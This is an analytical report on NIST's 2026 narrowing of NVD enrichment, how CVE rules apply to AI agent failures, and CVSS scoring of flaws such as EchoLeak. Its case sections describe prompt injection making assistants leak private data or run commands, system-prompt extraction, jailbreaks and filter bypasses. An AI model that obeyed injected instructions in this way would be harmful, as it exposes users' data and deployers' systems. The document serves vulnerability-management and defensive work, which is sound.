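NIST also applied the policy to old records. It moved backlogged records that had entered the NVD before 1 March 2026 to "Not Scheduled" and promised only to consider them later. *NVD Gives Up* (Jericho, 2026), by a blogger with experience of commercial vulnerability databases, recorded that the main queue fell by 90%, from 32,495 on Tuesday to 3,255 on Wednesday. Almost the entire drop came from moving records without enriching them, since the "Not Scheduled" category had about 29,200 more records than the "Deferred" category it replaced.

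The new category then shrank from 123,755 records on 15 April to 46,788 on 7 May, in steps of roughly 20,000. None of the other counts that Jericho (2026) tracked in *The NVD Shell Game & Schrödinger’s Enriched Vulnerability* showed a corresponding rise. The records probably moved to "Modified After Enrichment", a category Jericho had set aside as irrelevant. NIST had announced that it would move the records it deferred in 2025 there, in batches. There were 94,546 of these, and the new category had shrunk by 76,967, so one more batch would have roughly completed the move. These older records already had some enrichment, but it might be out of date.

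Jericho also doubts that NIST knows what software the federal government uses, since many agencies could not produce an accurate list themselves. This seems right, and NIST has not published a list of the products it will cover, so users can't predict whether it will enrich a given flaw. Jericho treats the short queue of 3,255 recent, unfinished records as further evidence that NIST's list misses a lot. This argument is weaker, because the size of the queue doesn't show how many products NIST considers eligible.

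In practice NIST has read its criteria broadly. Bos examined the 13,441 records that CNAs published in the first two months of the policy, leaving out rejected ones:

| Outcome by mid-June 2026 | Records | Share of all |
|---|---|---|
| Selected for enrichment | 8,342 | 62% |
| Analysed by NIST | 6,759 | 50% |
| Selected but still waiting | 1,583 | 12% |
| Not scheduled | 5,099 | 38% |

Almost all of the analysed records had a CPE statement. Only 2,645 records, about a fifth of those published, had a severity score from NIST. This matters to anyone required to use NIST's scores. Bos mentions that FedRAMP, the US programme for approving cloud services for government use, requires cloud companies to use them. The article appeared on the site of a company that sells a supplement to the NVD's data and so has a commercial interest in the gaps, but the counts are specific enough for others to check.

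The median time to analysis fell from more than ten days in January to about four in May and two in June. Bos rightly warns that these figures make NIST look faster than it is, because they leave out records still in the queue. This affects June most, since the only June records counted were ones NIST had finished within days.

The decline looks worse when measured by severity scores alone. In Poleg, *Share of published vulnerabilities NVD has rated*, the share of new records with a score from NIST falls from over 90% in early 2024 to about an eighth in mid-2026. Poleg attributes this to submissions tripling while NIST's output held steady. But NIST began leaving scores to others in June 2025 and made that its policy in April 2026, so the fall partly reflects a decision to stop scoring. Bos's figure of 50% is a better measure of the share of new records NIST analyses.

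The priority groups have probably become too large for NIST to handle since then. If NIST still selected 62% of new records, it would have selected about 6,000 in July and 10,700 in November, compared with an estimated capacity of 5,300. The share may even have risen, because much of the surge came from suppliers such as Microsoft, Apple and Linux, whose operating systems are clearly critical software. Unless NIST has become much faster or stricter, a second backlog is likely to be forming among the records it has promised to handle.

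NIST will quickly enrich a neglected flaw once CISA adds it to the KEV catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, but by then somebody has been attacked. The catalogue is also far from complete. It had 1,559 entries in April, while the security company Flashpoint had listed more than 7,000 exploited vulnerabilities, according to Jericho. Over 800 of those had no CVE ID, so the NVD couldn't have enriched them under any rules.

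### Whether the rules leave out AI agents

The definition underlying NIST's categories depends on what software can do, so it could cover the frameworks people use to build AI agents. A program that runs an agent's code on a company's server has direct access to computing resources. Still, there was some reason to expect that NIST would leave these frameworks out. The executive order dates from 2021, before they existed in their present form. The categories in Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog, will enrich only highest-risk CVEs* (2026) include operating systems, container environments and identity management systems, none of which sounds much like an agent framework.

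Langflow makes a reasonable test. It is one of the frameworks that Google singled out for their many flaws, and its records contain the sort of mistake that agent products make. Copies of the NVD's data give these dates for four of them:

| CVE ID | The flaw | Published in 2026 | Product name present by |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-27966 | A component for reading data files lets an attacker run any Python code through prompt injection | 26 February | 28 February |
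| CVE-2026-14499 | A logged-in user can run commands through the Python component | 18 July | 21 July |
| CVE-2026-13446 | The program contains a built-in password or key | 18 July | 21 July |
| CVE-2026-9196 | The program runs code that a model has written before the user approves it | 5 August | 7 August |

The February record, from cve.yack.one's *CVE-2026-27966* (2026), shows how quickly NIST could work under the old policy. The other three, from Secualive's *CVE-2026-14499* (2026), Secualive's *CVE-2026-13446* (2026) and cve.yack.one's *CVE-2026-9196* (2026), each got a product name within about three days under the new rules, so NIST almost certainly treats Langflow as a priority.

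A fifth record, CVE-2026-13448, supports this. It describes a way to run code on a Langflow server without logging in, because a list of forbidden components left out several that can execute code. Enginsight's *CVE-2026-13448* gives the record's early status as "awaiting analysis". According to NIST's *Vulnerability Status*, the NVD's data feed still uses this older name for records that NIST has marked for enrichment. The feed would have listed a record outside the priority groups as "Deferred".

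Enrichment started more slowly for an earlier flaw in LangChain, another popular framework. CNAs published CVE-2025-68664 on 23 December 2025, and the change history in cve.yack.one's *CVE-2025-68664* (2025) shows a LangChain product name and a last update on 13 January. The holidays may explain the delay. Nothing here suggests that NIST has been slower with agent frameworks since April.

The Langflow records also show why enrichment is useful. IBM's descriptions use the name "IBM Langflow OSS", while the February record uses "Langflow". Both have the same CPE name in the NVD, so a scanner that searches for that name can find all of these flaws.

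However, Langflow is a well-known product backed by a large company, so these records are weak evidence of how NIST treats an agent that one volunteer maintains. NIST doesn't publish which priority group a record belongs to. The 5,099 unscheduled records in Bos's sample may well include flaws in smaller agents.

They also all describe mistakes in code. Even the flaw that an attacker reaches by prompt injection came from a setting that allowed dangerous code. Version 1.8.0 fixed it, so an analyst could write an accurate version range. More enrichment capacity would not help with an agent that is merely easy to mislead, because an analyst would have no safe version to name.

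### Using AI to enrich the records

NIST's longer-term plan is automation. In August 2026, Booth and Jon Boyens, acting chief of NIST's Computer Security Division, wrote in *Shaping the NVD for the Future* that the agency had begun work on V-etalon, a tool that uses AI to help with enrichment. They planned to release it on GitHub and invite others to help improve it. NIST is also revising the CPE specification, which is more than a decade old, partly to make it work better for hardware.

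On 17 September NIST held a webinar on an "AI agentic workflow" for enrichment, presumably the same project or a related one. The announcement, NIST's *ITL AI Webinar* (2026), lists the architecture, problems encountered and early results as topics. It gives no accuracy figures and no estimate of how many records the system could process, so it is impossible to tell whether automation will let NIST cover all new records or only help with the priority groups.

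A language model seems well suited to some parts of the job, such as sorting links by type, suggesting a weakness type, or working out that "IBM Langflow OSS" and "Langflow" are the same product. It could also propose CPE names, which an analyst can check against the dictionary fairly easily. CPE takes up most of the time, so if a tool cut that time to almost nothing, the team could process more than twice as many records. That would raise the estimated capacity above 10,600 a month, close to what the priority groups would have needed in November.

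Severity scoring is a less promising place to start using AI. The Inspector General's staff tested an AI model on it and found the model about as inconsistent as the human specialists.

Human review could also become the new bottleneck. If people still check every record before publication, as they do now, automation can only speed up the work before that check. Checking only a sample could raise output much further, but more mistakes would reach scanners.

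An AI agent that works from a record's references, as NIST's analysts do, would enrich another fake record like the SQLite ones just as readily as they would, and faster. To prevent this, NIST would have to make checking flaws against the source code part of its job, which it has so far largely left to the CNAs.

NIST issued a formal request for information on 12 August, with public comments due by 13 October. Poireault (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*, counts 30 questions about what the NVD should change and how it should use AI. NIST wrote that periodic scans, fixed priorities and manual repairs no longer work well enough, and that defenders want enrichment in close to real time. CyberScoop's *NIST wants to overhaul its vulnerability database for the AI age* reports that NIST also asked how to make AI systems' decisions transparent and auditable.

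In July the Trump administration announced Gold Eagle, a Treasury clearinghouse for sharing information on AI threats. The White House has also partnered with Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute on a system called VINCE, which will collect and distribute reports of flaws that AI discovers. CyberScoop found it unclear how Gold Eagle would work with the NVD. It would be sensible to settle this before the new projects begin producing their own records, because NIST and CISA spent 20 months duplicating each other's enrichment while paying the same contractor.

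## When an AI failure qualifies for a CVE ID

NIST's analysts can enrich a CVE record only after a CNA has decided that the problem is a vulnerability and published the record. That decision is usually easy for a coding mistake, but when an AI agent misbehaves, the CVE Program's rules leave much of it to the CNA's judgment. Most CNAs would probably assign an ID if an agent disclosed one customer's data to another, and most would probably refuse one for a trick that makes a chatbot swear. Many real failures fall between these two cases.

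### What counts as a vulnerability

The CVE Program's rules define a vulnerability as an instance of "one or more weaknesses in a Product that ...", with harm to confidentiality, integrity or availability. After a semicolon, the definition adds "a set of conditions or behaviors" that allows someone to violate "an explicit or implicit security policy". The rules don't specify whether a flaw has to meet both descriptions or only one.

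This definition doesn't require a faulty line of code. Obeying instructions in a stranger's email is a behaviour, and the policy it violates (strangers may not command the user's assistant) can be implicit, so prompt injection fits the definition fairly easily. The main limit is the word "security". Longpre and colleagues define an AI flaw in much the same way, but without that limit.

Other rules narrow the definition, and four of them matter most for AI:

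1. A condition with no security impact should not count. Examples of a security impact are giving an attacker more access and making a product less available.
2. Getting past "inherently imperfect detection" should not count, unless the detection method is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific flaw.
3. Insecure default settings should count, although a CNA may make an exception for defaults that are widely known and consistently well documented.
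4. A product that somebody has modified to make it malicious may count. This leaves room for the deliberately backdoored models that NVIDIA would also allow.

No antivirus software recognises every virus, so under the CVE programme's rule on detection, one missed virus doesn't show that the software has a vulnerability. Many AI products have filters for hostile prompts, which also miss some. The programme clarified the rule in August 2026 but did not define how bad a filter must be before it is "fundamentally ineffective".

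### Who decides, and how many IDs to assign

The CNA with the most appropriate scope decides first whether a flaw is a vulnerability. If a supplier accepts that its product has a vulnerability, other CNAs should agree, but no similar rule applies when a supplier denies it. A CNA that can't decide after a good-faith effort should assign an ID, so that people have a name for the "Vulnerability-like" issue.

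The number of IDs depends mainly on whether a developer could fix the flaws independently. Two flaws that could be fixed independently should get two IDs, and a CNA that isn't sure should assign one. Products that are vulnerable because they share the same code share an ID. When products are vulnerable because of a feature or specification they all use, each product that uses it insecurely gets its own ID if there is a secure way to use it. Otherwise, a single ID covers them all.

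In applying this last rule to prompt injection, CNAs seem to have assumed that developers can use a language model securely by limiting what it can reach, for instance by never giving an agent both private data and a way to send data out. They therefore give these flaws separate IDs for each product. This reading is better than the literal one. No developer can make a model reliably ignore instructions hidden in a document, so somebody taking the rule literally could argue that every prompt-injection flaw should share one ID, which would be useless.

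If a flaw is already public and the CNA declines to assign an ID or doesn't respond within 72 hours, the CNA's Root (the organisation that supervises it) must decide whether there is a vulnerability. If there is, the Root must direct another CNA to assign an ID within 72 hours of learning of the refusal. If the flaw isn't public and the CNA accepts that it exists but won't assign an ID, the requester can ask a CNA of Last Resort. If the CNA denies that there is a vulnerability, the requester must use the programme's dispute procedure.

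The CVE Board discussed one such dispute on 7 January 2026. The CVE Program's minutes omit the names and whether the product involved AI. A vendor's CNA did not consider a reported problem a vulnerability, so a second CNA took the matter to MITRE on the researcher's behalf. MITRE put the two in touch, and the second CNA eventually published the record itself. The Board also clarified that the 72 hours for assigning an ID start only once someone has determined that there is a vulnerability. Determining whether a behavioural failure is a vulnerability is the hard part, so a CNA could take weeks over it without missing the deadline.

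### The rule against excluding AI

In May 2024 the CVE Program announced new rules and gave CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) until 8 August to comply. Under rule 4.2.2.4 (4.2.3 in the current edition), CNAs "MUST NOT consider the type of technology" as the sole basis for deciding whether to assign an ID. The rule's examples of technology types include cloud services, artificial intelligence and machine learning.

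The word "sole" limits the rule. Microsoft could not have refused EchoLeak an ID merely because Copilot is an AI product or a cloud service. But a CNA can still refuse a report because the failure had no security impact, or because somebody only got past an imperfect filter. It can also decide that the potential harm was not significant, and the announcement lets the CNA decide what "significant harm" means. The rule also means that a failure doesn't qualify just because a language model was involved. A CNA that wants to reject jailbreaks needs a reason specific to jailbreaks, and the other rules contain several.

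### The AI Working Group's playbook

The programme has been trying to write something more specific since 2024. Its AI Working Group grew out of a few extra meetings, and in August of that year the Board asked for a charter so that it could vote on the group formally. According to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Notes* (2024), the CNAs of last resort kept getting the same types of question about AI. The group was working on four topics:

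1. Flaws in AI tools, which it considered straightforward.
2. Whether poor output from an AI product is a vulnerability.
3. Whether it is a vulnerability if, for example, an organisation uses a product trained on medical conditions for business decisions and gets poor results.
4. How to identify the affected version of a service that its supplier updates every day or more often.

The rules seem to settle the second and third topics in most cases, because a bad answer with no security impact should not qualify for a CVE ID. The fourth is harder to settle, though the rules let a record identify an affected product by date.

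By December 2024 the group had 30 members and had drawn up a survey on what was "CVE-able" in AI (CVE Program, 2024). The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Notes* (2025) from 22 January report "surprisingly mixed results". The notes give no figures, but even people who had volunteered to work on the question disagreed about specific cases.

*No CVE, No Problem*, a blog post by the security company Zafran, describes an early distinction that the group suggested. Prompt injection that only gets past a detector would generally not qualify for a CVE ID, but it could qualify if it exposes personal data or reveals hidden functionality, because those are classic security weaknesses. This is close to the rule on imperfect detection, and it makes eligibility depend on what the attacker achieved.

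The group then started on a playbook for triaging reports about AI and assigning IDs. In spring 2025 it planned to review a first draft on 12 May, along with a proposal to add AI tags to records, according to the CVE Program. By the time of later CVE Program minutes, the first draft was expected by 7 July. On 1 October the Board got an update on the draft, which dealt with issues such as prompt injection and model deserialization bugs (flaws in how software loads a saved model), according to the program's minutes for that meeting. The group emphasised that most issues arise in the applications of AI models and not in the models themselves. This resembles NVIDIA's position but is weaker, since it leaves open that some models have vulnerabilities of their own.

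At that meeting the Board was still discussing whether to publish the playbook as a white paper or a blog post. The programme does not seem to have published it in either form since. Its August 2026 rules name several other documents that CNAs may need to consult, but not the playbook. CNAs evidently want more help. After a workshop in October 2025, the CVE Program listed AI-related vulnerabilities among the topics that needed deeper coverage next time.

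### Two weakness types for language models

The CWE catalogue already has separate entries for problems with a model's input and output. CWE-1427 applies when a product builds prompts from outside data in a way that leaves the model unable to distinguish users' input from the developer's directives. CWE-1426 applies when a product uses a generative model and doesn't adequately check its output against a security, content or privacy policy. Suppose an assistant reads a hostile web page, writes a destructive command and passes it to a program that runs it. CWE-1427 could cover how the product put the page into the prompt, and CWE-1426 could cover the failure to check the command. Fixing either weakness might prevent the damage.

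The catalogue allows analysts to use CWE-1427 for real flaws, but only when the cause is how the product builds its prompts. According to the guidance that CIRCL reproduces, jailbreaking may have a different root cause, but the guidance doesn't name an entry for it. The CWE-1427 entry also lists training as a stage at which the weakness can arise, if the training didn't account for malicious inputs. Such a weakness becomes a vulnerability only when it occurs in a particular product and someone can exploit it.

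MITRE discourages analysts from using CWE-1426, *Improper Validation of Generative AI Output*, because people often misinterpret the entry and it may change substantially. It recommends CWE-77, command injection, for most prompt injection, and CWE-94, code injection, when a product feeds a model's output directly to something that executes code. This advice was still on the page in April 2025, although the catalogue already had CWE-1427 by then. The advice is probably why EchoLeak first appeared under CWE-77. CWE-1427 is a subtype of CWE-77, so that label was imprecise but not wrong.

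Unsurprisingly, given this advice, few records use the AI-specific entries. A July 2026 copy of GCVE's *Improper Validation of Generative AI Output* lists just three records under CWE-1426, compared with CIRCL's 29 under CWE-1427. One concerns Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's programming editor, and the other two concern Mattermost, a workplace chat program. In one Mattermost record, an attacker could use prompt injection to extract data because the AI plugin did not restrict which domains the model could contact. In the other, a plugin failed to enforce permissions, so users could find out when others had read a channel. That record describes no unchecked model output, so it looks like the sort of misuse MITRE warned about.

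Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, made a broader count and found many more. A system of AI agents classified about 128,000 CVEs from 2021 to 2025. About 0.52% of them, or roughly 670, involved adversarial attacks on AI, and another 1.05% were traditional flaws in the AI supply chain. The adversarial category is wider than prompt injection, and many of the records are older than CWE-1427. Even so, searching only for the two AI weakness types would probably miss most of the relevant flaws.

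MITRE is still adapting CWE to AI. Its *News & Events* (2026) reports that a release in April added a view that collects weaknesses common in AI products, and that CWE 5.0 in October let entries refer to stages of AI development. These changes should make it easier to label a flaw correctly once a CNA has accepted it, but they don't help the CNA decide whether to accept it.

### Four cases

The rules are easier to judge when applied to specific failures. The first three cases below have CVE IDs, and the fourth is a type of attack.

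| Failure | What was violated | Affected product and versions | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection discloses a private issue (CVE-2024-3303) | Confidentiality of somebody's data | GitLab EE from 16.0, before 17.6.5, 17.7.4 or 17.8.2 | Upgrade |
| A chat assistant reveals its system prompt (CVE-2026-126767) | Secrecy of the developer's instructions | REMS through 1.0.0 | None listed |
| A model file defeats a framework's safe-loading option (CVE-2025-32434) | The option's promise to load only weights | PyTorch through 2.5.1 | Upgrade |
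| One jailbreak works on many models | The developers' rules on content | Many models, with no common version | Retraining or filters, which help only partly |

Developers use GitLab to store code and track tasks and bugs, which GitLab calls issues. An attacker could use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue. That is a clear breach of confidentiality, and GitLab assigned the CVE ID itself, so there was no dispute with the supplier. A reasonable CNA would be unlikely to refuse an ID for this flaw.

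CNAs might still disagree about what GitLab fixed. The record that CIRCL reproduces lists exact versions but not what GitLab changed, and the two reports it links to require permission to read. GitLab may have cut off the assistant's access to the data or blocked only one form of the attack. If somebody later gets the same data with different wording, the CNA could assign a new ID or keep using the old one, because the rules leave incomplete fixes to its discretion.

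A version number isn't always enough to identify such a flaw. The code editor Windsurf added file names to the user's prompt, so an attacker could put instructions to the model in a file name (CVE-2025-36730). Tenable's record specifies version 1.10.7 "in Write mode using SWE-1 model". The same version might resist the attack with a different model, but a scanner that reads only version numbers couldn't detect the difference. Suppliers also make ordinary mistakes when they list affected versions. Salesforce's description of CVE-2025-64318, a prompt-injection flaw in one of its programming tools, covers every version before 1.12.1, as does the record's list of affected versions. But the record's CPE range stops at 1.11.6, so a scanner that relied on it would miss the versions in between.

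The chat assistant in REMS, a monitoring product from OpsTree, would reveal its hidden instructions (its system prompt). VulnCheck assigned the flaw a CVE ID, and the record cites no advisory from OpsTree.

A CNA could reasonably assign this ID because OpsTree had hidden the instructions, which implies a policy that users should not read them. According to the record, the instructions could also help an attacker write further prompt injections. Another CNA could just as reasonably refuse, because some AI companies publish their system prompts and reading one doesn't by itself give an attacker access to anything else. If the instructions had contained a password, nearly everyone would agree there was a vulnerability, though they might blame it on whoever put the password there.

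The choice of fix depends on how that disagreement is resolved. A filter that blocks requests to ignore the rules would stop the obvious wording but probably miss other phrasings. OpsTree could instead remove anything sensitive from the instructions, so it wouldn't matter much if the assistant revealed them. A CNA might then accept that the vulnerability was gone, even though the assistant would behave exactly as before.

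PyTorch, a widely used framework for building and running models, has a loading option that is supposed to accept a model's weights and refuse anything that could run as code. *Last Week in AI Security* (2026) reports that CVE-2025-32434 let an attacker bypass this option in version 2.5.1 and earlier, which violated an explicit security guarantee. The ID applies to the framework regardless of which model is in the file, and it also covers applications that include the vulnerable code.

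The right decision is less clear when a framework loads files unsafely by default and warns about this in its documentation. Under one rule, CNAs should count default settings that enable direct exploitation as vulnerabilities. Under another, they may exclude defaults that are well documented and widely known. An experienced programmer may know never to open an untrusted model file this way, while a hospital researcher who downloads a model from the internet may not know the risk. A CNA's decision will depend on which of these people it considers the typical user.

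Suppose a jailbreak prompt makes 20 companies' chatbots explain how to build a weapon. The attacker is the user, who gets no one else's data, gains no extra access to the system and can't stop it from working. The jailbreak therefore has no security impact under the CVE rules, however dangerous the answer may be to other people. A CNA could also reject the report because the chatbots' refusals are a form of imperfect protection.

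A string that defeats every model might still qualify for an ID, because the rules make an exception for protections that are fundamentally ineffective. But the more models the string works on, the less useful the IDs become. The companies' models don't share vulnerable code, so under the usual rule a string that worked on 20 of them would get 20 IDs. A company that updated its model weekly would also struggle to list the affected versions. The lack of a complete fix doesn't rule out an ID, because CNAs should assign IDs whether or not a fix is available.

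The answer changes if the chatbot can take actions. If a shop's assistant can issue refunds, a customer might use the same string to get one without returning anything. That would be an unauthorised change to the shop's accounts, which violates integrity. If the assistant is a publicly available product, most CNAs could accept a vulnerability in it without accepting one in the model.

### Fixes without a record

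Several suppliers, including GitLab, Salesforce, Mattermost and Microsoft, have assigned CVE IDs to prompt-injection flaws in their own products. OpenAI (2025) has a narrower policy. It assigns IDs to important, exploitable flaws in software it distributes, but "will generally not reserve a CVE ID for server-side issues". The policy excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and policy bypasses, which OpenAI asks people to report through separate safety channels.

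The policy doesn't mention prompt injection. If an attacker used it to steal a user's files through ChatGPT, the failure should fall within the policy's scope because it would compromise the confidentiality of data. But it would generally get no ID, because it would happen on OpenAI's servers. The same attack on a programming agent that customers install might well get one. Microsoft did assign an ID to EchoLeak, even though it affected a service that ran entirely on Microsoft's own machines.

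OpenAI's policy may still comply with the rule against excluding a type of technology. The word "generally" allows exceptions, and OpenAI could argue that it considers whether customers have to do anything. But the rules recommend disclosing a flaw and assigning an ID if it could cause significant harm, or if other parties need to take action or assess their risk. Customers may need to assess their risk even when they have nothing to install.

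If a researcher shows that a stranger's email could make a law firm's hosted assistant send out extracts from client files, the supplier can fix the flaw on its servers the same day. The firm is then safe from that attack, but it doesn't know whether someone has already used it. Unless the firm hears about the flaw, it won't know to search its logs for the right period or to consider whether it must inform its clients. The supplier could tell its customers privately, which would deal with the most urgent part of the problem. But other companies that make similar assistants would not learn that the attack works, and a buyer comparing two products could not tell which one had failed this way. Hosted agents would also look safer than installed ones in any count of CVE Records, because fewer of their flaws had been recorded.

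The rules do little to prevent silent fixes. They recommend disclosure for harmful flaws but don't require it, and a CNA must not assign an ID to a flaw that nobody expects to make public. If the finder publishes, a policy like OpenAI's can speed up the process, because when a CNA has documented in advance that it won't assign an ID, the Root has to decide whether a public flaw is a vulnerability. But someone has to tell the Root about the flaw, and a researcher who has already been paid and thanked may not bother.

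It's reasonable to object to recording every flaw in a hosted service, because most customers can't do anything about them and the extra records would distract people who already have too many to review. According to the CVE Program, the CVE Board planned in January 2025 to propose a conference panel on cloud vulnerabilities and "no-action CVEs". The extra records seem manageable, though, because those for products that exist only as hosted services must be tagged as such. An administrator who only wants to know what to patch can filter them out.

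## Whether CVSS can rate flaws in AI agents

Once a CNA accepts that an agent has a vulnerability, somebody has to rate its severity. CVSS can produce a score for most such flaws, and its strange-looking formula works reasonably well. The ratings entered into the formula are less reliable, because a person has to choose them and trained people often choose differently for the same flaw, even in ordinary software. Agents make several of these choices harder.

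### The ratings and the formula

The most widely used version of CVSS is 3.1, from 2019. An analyst rates eight attributes of a flaw, called the base metrics, and most of the ratings have a numerical weight. Mell, Spring and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation*, list them:

| Metric | What the analyst decides | Ratings and weights |
|---|---|---|
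| Attack vector | How close the attacker must be | Network 0.85, adjacent 0.62, local 0.55, physical 0.2 |
| Attack complexity | Whether the attack needs preparation or extra knowledge | Low 0.77, high 0.44 |
| Privileges required | What access the attacker needs beforehand | None 0.85, low 0.62, high 0.27 |
| User interaction | Whether another person must take part | None 0.85, required 0.62 |
| Scope | Whether the attack can affect things outside the flawed component's security authority | Unchanged or changed |
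| Confidentiality, integrity and availability (three metrics) | How much of each the victim loses | High 0.56, low 0.22, none 0 |

Scope changes the formula instead of having a weight of its own. It also raises the weights for low and high privileges to 0.68 and 0.5. The ratings can combine in 2,592 ways.

The calculation in NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Equations* has four steps:

1. Combine the three losses: `L = 1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)`.
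2. Calculate the impact. If scope is unchanged, it is `6.42 × L`. If scope is changed, it is `7.52 × (L − 0.029) − 3.25 × (L − 0.02)^15`.
3. Multiply 8.22 by the weights for attack vector, complexity, privileges and user interaction. The result is the exploitability.
4. Add impact and exploitability, multiply by 1.08 if scope is changed, cap the result at 10 and round up to one decimal place.

If the impact is zero, the score is zero, however easy the attack is. Scores from 0.1 to 3.9 count as low, 4.0 to 6.9 as medium, 7.0 to 8.9 as high, and 9.0 or more as critical.

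### EchoLeak by hand

The copy of EchoLeak's record held by GCVE includes the vectors behind Microsoft's 9.3 and NIST's 7.5, which agree on six of the eight ratings. Both describe an attack over a network, with low complexity, no privileges and no user interaction, that causes a high loss of confidentiality and no loss of availability. The exploitability is therefore the same in both:

`8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89`

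NIST rated the scope as unchanged and found no loss of integrity. That leaves only the loss of confidentiality, so L is 0.56 and the impact is 6.42 × 0.56, or 3.60. Adding the exploitability score gives 7.48, which rounds up to 7.5.

Microsoft rated scope as changed and integrity loss as low. That makes L equal to 1 − 0.44 × 0.78, or 0.657, and the impact 4.72. Adding 3.89 gives 8.60, and multiplying by 1.08 gives 9.29, which rounds up to 9.3. The whole gap between the scores comes from these two choices:

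| | No integrity loss | Low integrity loss |
|---|---|---|
| **Scope unchanged** | 7.5 (NIST) | 8.2 |
| **Scope changed** | 8.6 | 9.3 (Microsoft) |

Scope adds 1.1 points and integrity adds 0.7. A company that treats critical flaws as emergencies would have acted at once on Microsoft's score but not on NIST's.

Neither organisation explains its choices in the record, but both sets are defensible. One could argue that the damage spread beyond the flawed component, because Copilot read emails and documents that belong to other Microsoft applications. One could also argue that it didn't, because Copilot, Outlook and the user's files belong to one service with one set of permissions, and Copilot disclosed only what it was already allowed to read. As for integrity, the attacker changed what Copilot wrote, but perhaps not any data the user had stored.

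Microsoft also rated three attributes for an optional "temporal" score. It recorded that exploit code was unproven, an official fix existed and the report was confirmed. STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) gives a temporal score of 8.1 for a later Copilot flaw with the same vector, so EchoLeak's would also be 8.1. A database that displays only base scores leaves out this lower score.

The two flaws have the same severity, but their EPSS estimates put the chance of exploitation at about 7% for EchoLeak and 0.5% for the later flaw, though the estimates may come from different dates. Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, lists a third Copilot flaw with a base score of 6.5 (*CVE-2025-53774*, 2025). The public descriptions of all three contain little more than the fact that somebody could obtain information, so an outsider can't tell why the third deserves a much lower score.

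### What version 4.0 changed

FIRST released CVSS 4.0 in November 2023. According to a vendor's article on Vulners, a vulnerability database, FIRST retired the scope metric because people were unsure how to use it and scored flaws inconsistently. Analysts instead rate the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability separately for the vulnerable system and for any "subsequent" systems that the attack affects.

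FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023) also splits user interaction into passive and active. Opening a page that somebody has secretly altered is passive, while dismissing a security warning is active. If an AI assistant reads a hostile email only when its owner asks a question, the owner takes part in the attack without knowing it, and an analyst using version 4.0 can rate that interaction as passive. In version 3.1, the analyst has to rate it as either none or required. For Microsoft's EchoLeak vector, changing the rating from none to required would lower the score from 9.3 to 8.2.

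CVSS version 4.0 added a metric called attack requirements, which covers conditions that the attacker doesn't control, such as having to win a race between two processes. It also has optional supplemental metrics, which add information but don't change the score.

Replacing the scope metric in CVSS 4.0 should make disagreements easier to see, but it won't end them. For EchoLeak, an analyst would still have to decide whether the mailbox is part of the vulnerable system or a subsequent one. CVSS 4.0 also has 11 base metrics instead of eight, which gives analysts more to disagree about, although some of the new definitions may be easier to apply.

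### The formula fits its makers' opinions

The CVSS formula has attracted criticism partly because the specification gives no reason for its constants or for raising a number to the 15th power. According to Mell and colleagues, members of the group that maintains CVSS rated a set of real flaws and assigned each resulting vector to one of five severity levels. They then hired mathematicians to find an equation that would score each vector within the range for its level. No equation did so perfectly, so the specification allows a deviation of 0.5 points.

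To test the result, Mell and colleagues took the 66 vectors that account for 90% of the flaws in the NVD. Twelve experts from the same group compared vectors in pairs and judged which was more severe and whether the difference was large. The researchers combined the answers by a vote, then found the set of scores closest to the official CVSS scores that was consistent with all the combined judgements. The official scores differed from that set by 0.13 points on average and by 0.40 at most.

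This is good evidence that the formula does what its makers intended, but not independent evidence that they are right about severity, since they supplied both the original judgements and the ones in the test. The experts also compared finished vectors, so the study didn't test whether two people would choose the same vector for the same flaw. The 1.8-point gap between EchoLeak's scores is more than four times the largest error that Mell and colleagues found in the formula.

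### How often raters agree

The Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General tested how consistently people choose CVSS vectors. It drew a random sample of 72 flaws and divided them among three of its cybersecurity specialists, so that two rated each flaw with version 3.1. The two specialists chose identical vectors for only eight (12%) of the 69 flaws the office managed to analyse.

The 12% figure makes the disagreement look worse than it is, because a pair failed the test if it differed on even one of the eight ratings. If two specialists were equally likely to agree on each rating, and agreeing on one made them no more likely to agree on another, they would produce identical vectors for 12% of flaws by agreeing on each rating about 77% of the time (0.77^8 ≈ 0.12). The true rate of agreement could be as high as 89%, if every mismatched pair differed on just one rating.

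But even 76% agreement isn't impressive, because some of it would happen by chance. Many flaws are open to attack over a network, for example, so two people who always guessed "network" would agree every time.

The Inspector General did not report how far apart the scores were, and different vectors can give the same score. For instance, low privileges and required user interaction have the same weight when scope is unchanged, so an analyst who confuses them may still get the right score. But disagreeing on two ratings can move a flaw from high to critical, as EchoLeak shows. The sample was also only 69 flaws, so the true rate of identical vectors could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 21%.

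NIST replied that this inconsistency was a reason for the NVD to do the scoring. NVD analysts get several months of training, and a second person checks every score, so readers can compare flaws from different suppliers on roughly the same basis. The Inspector General's specialists were not NVD analysts, so the test doesn't refute NIST's argument. NIST officials also warned that suppliers might give biased scores, but the Inspector General said the officials had provided no evidence of bias.

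The argument for one team of raters matters more now that NIST no longer routinely adds its own score. Hundreds of CNAs rate flaws in their own way, and a reader usually sees only one score. If Microsoft published EchoLeak today, NIST might not add its 7.5, and readers would not see that the two ratings differed.

### Comparisons with other systems

Researchers were criticising CVSS long before AI agents became common. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier work that found the specification vague, the formula unjustified and the scores bunched together. It also cites studies of how much raters differ when they score the same flaw.

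Koscinski and colleagues examined whether CVSS agrees with other ways of ranking flaws. They took 600 flaws that Microsoft disclosed on four monthly update days between April and July 2024. They compared Microsoft's CVSS scores with EPSS, SSVC (the decision tree that recommends how urgently to act) and the Exploitability Index, a research system that estimates the likelihood of exploitation from a flaw's description and the product's history. EPSS scores were available for 458 of the flaws.

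The four systems hardly agreed. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was between −0.01 and 0.03 for every pair of systems. Only five flaws appeared on all four systems' lists of top-ranked flaws, which ranged from 10 to 100 entries.

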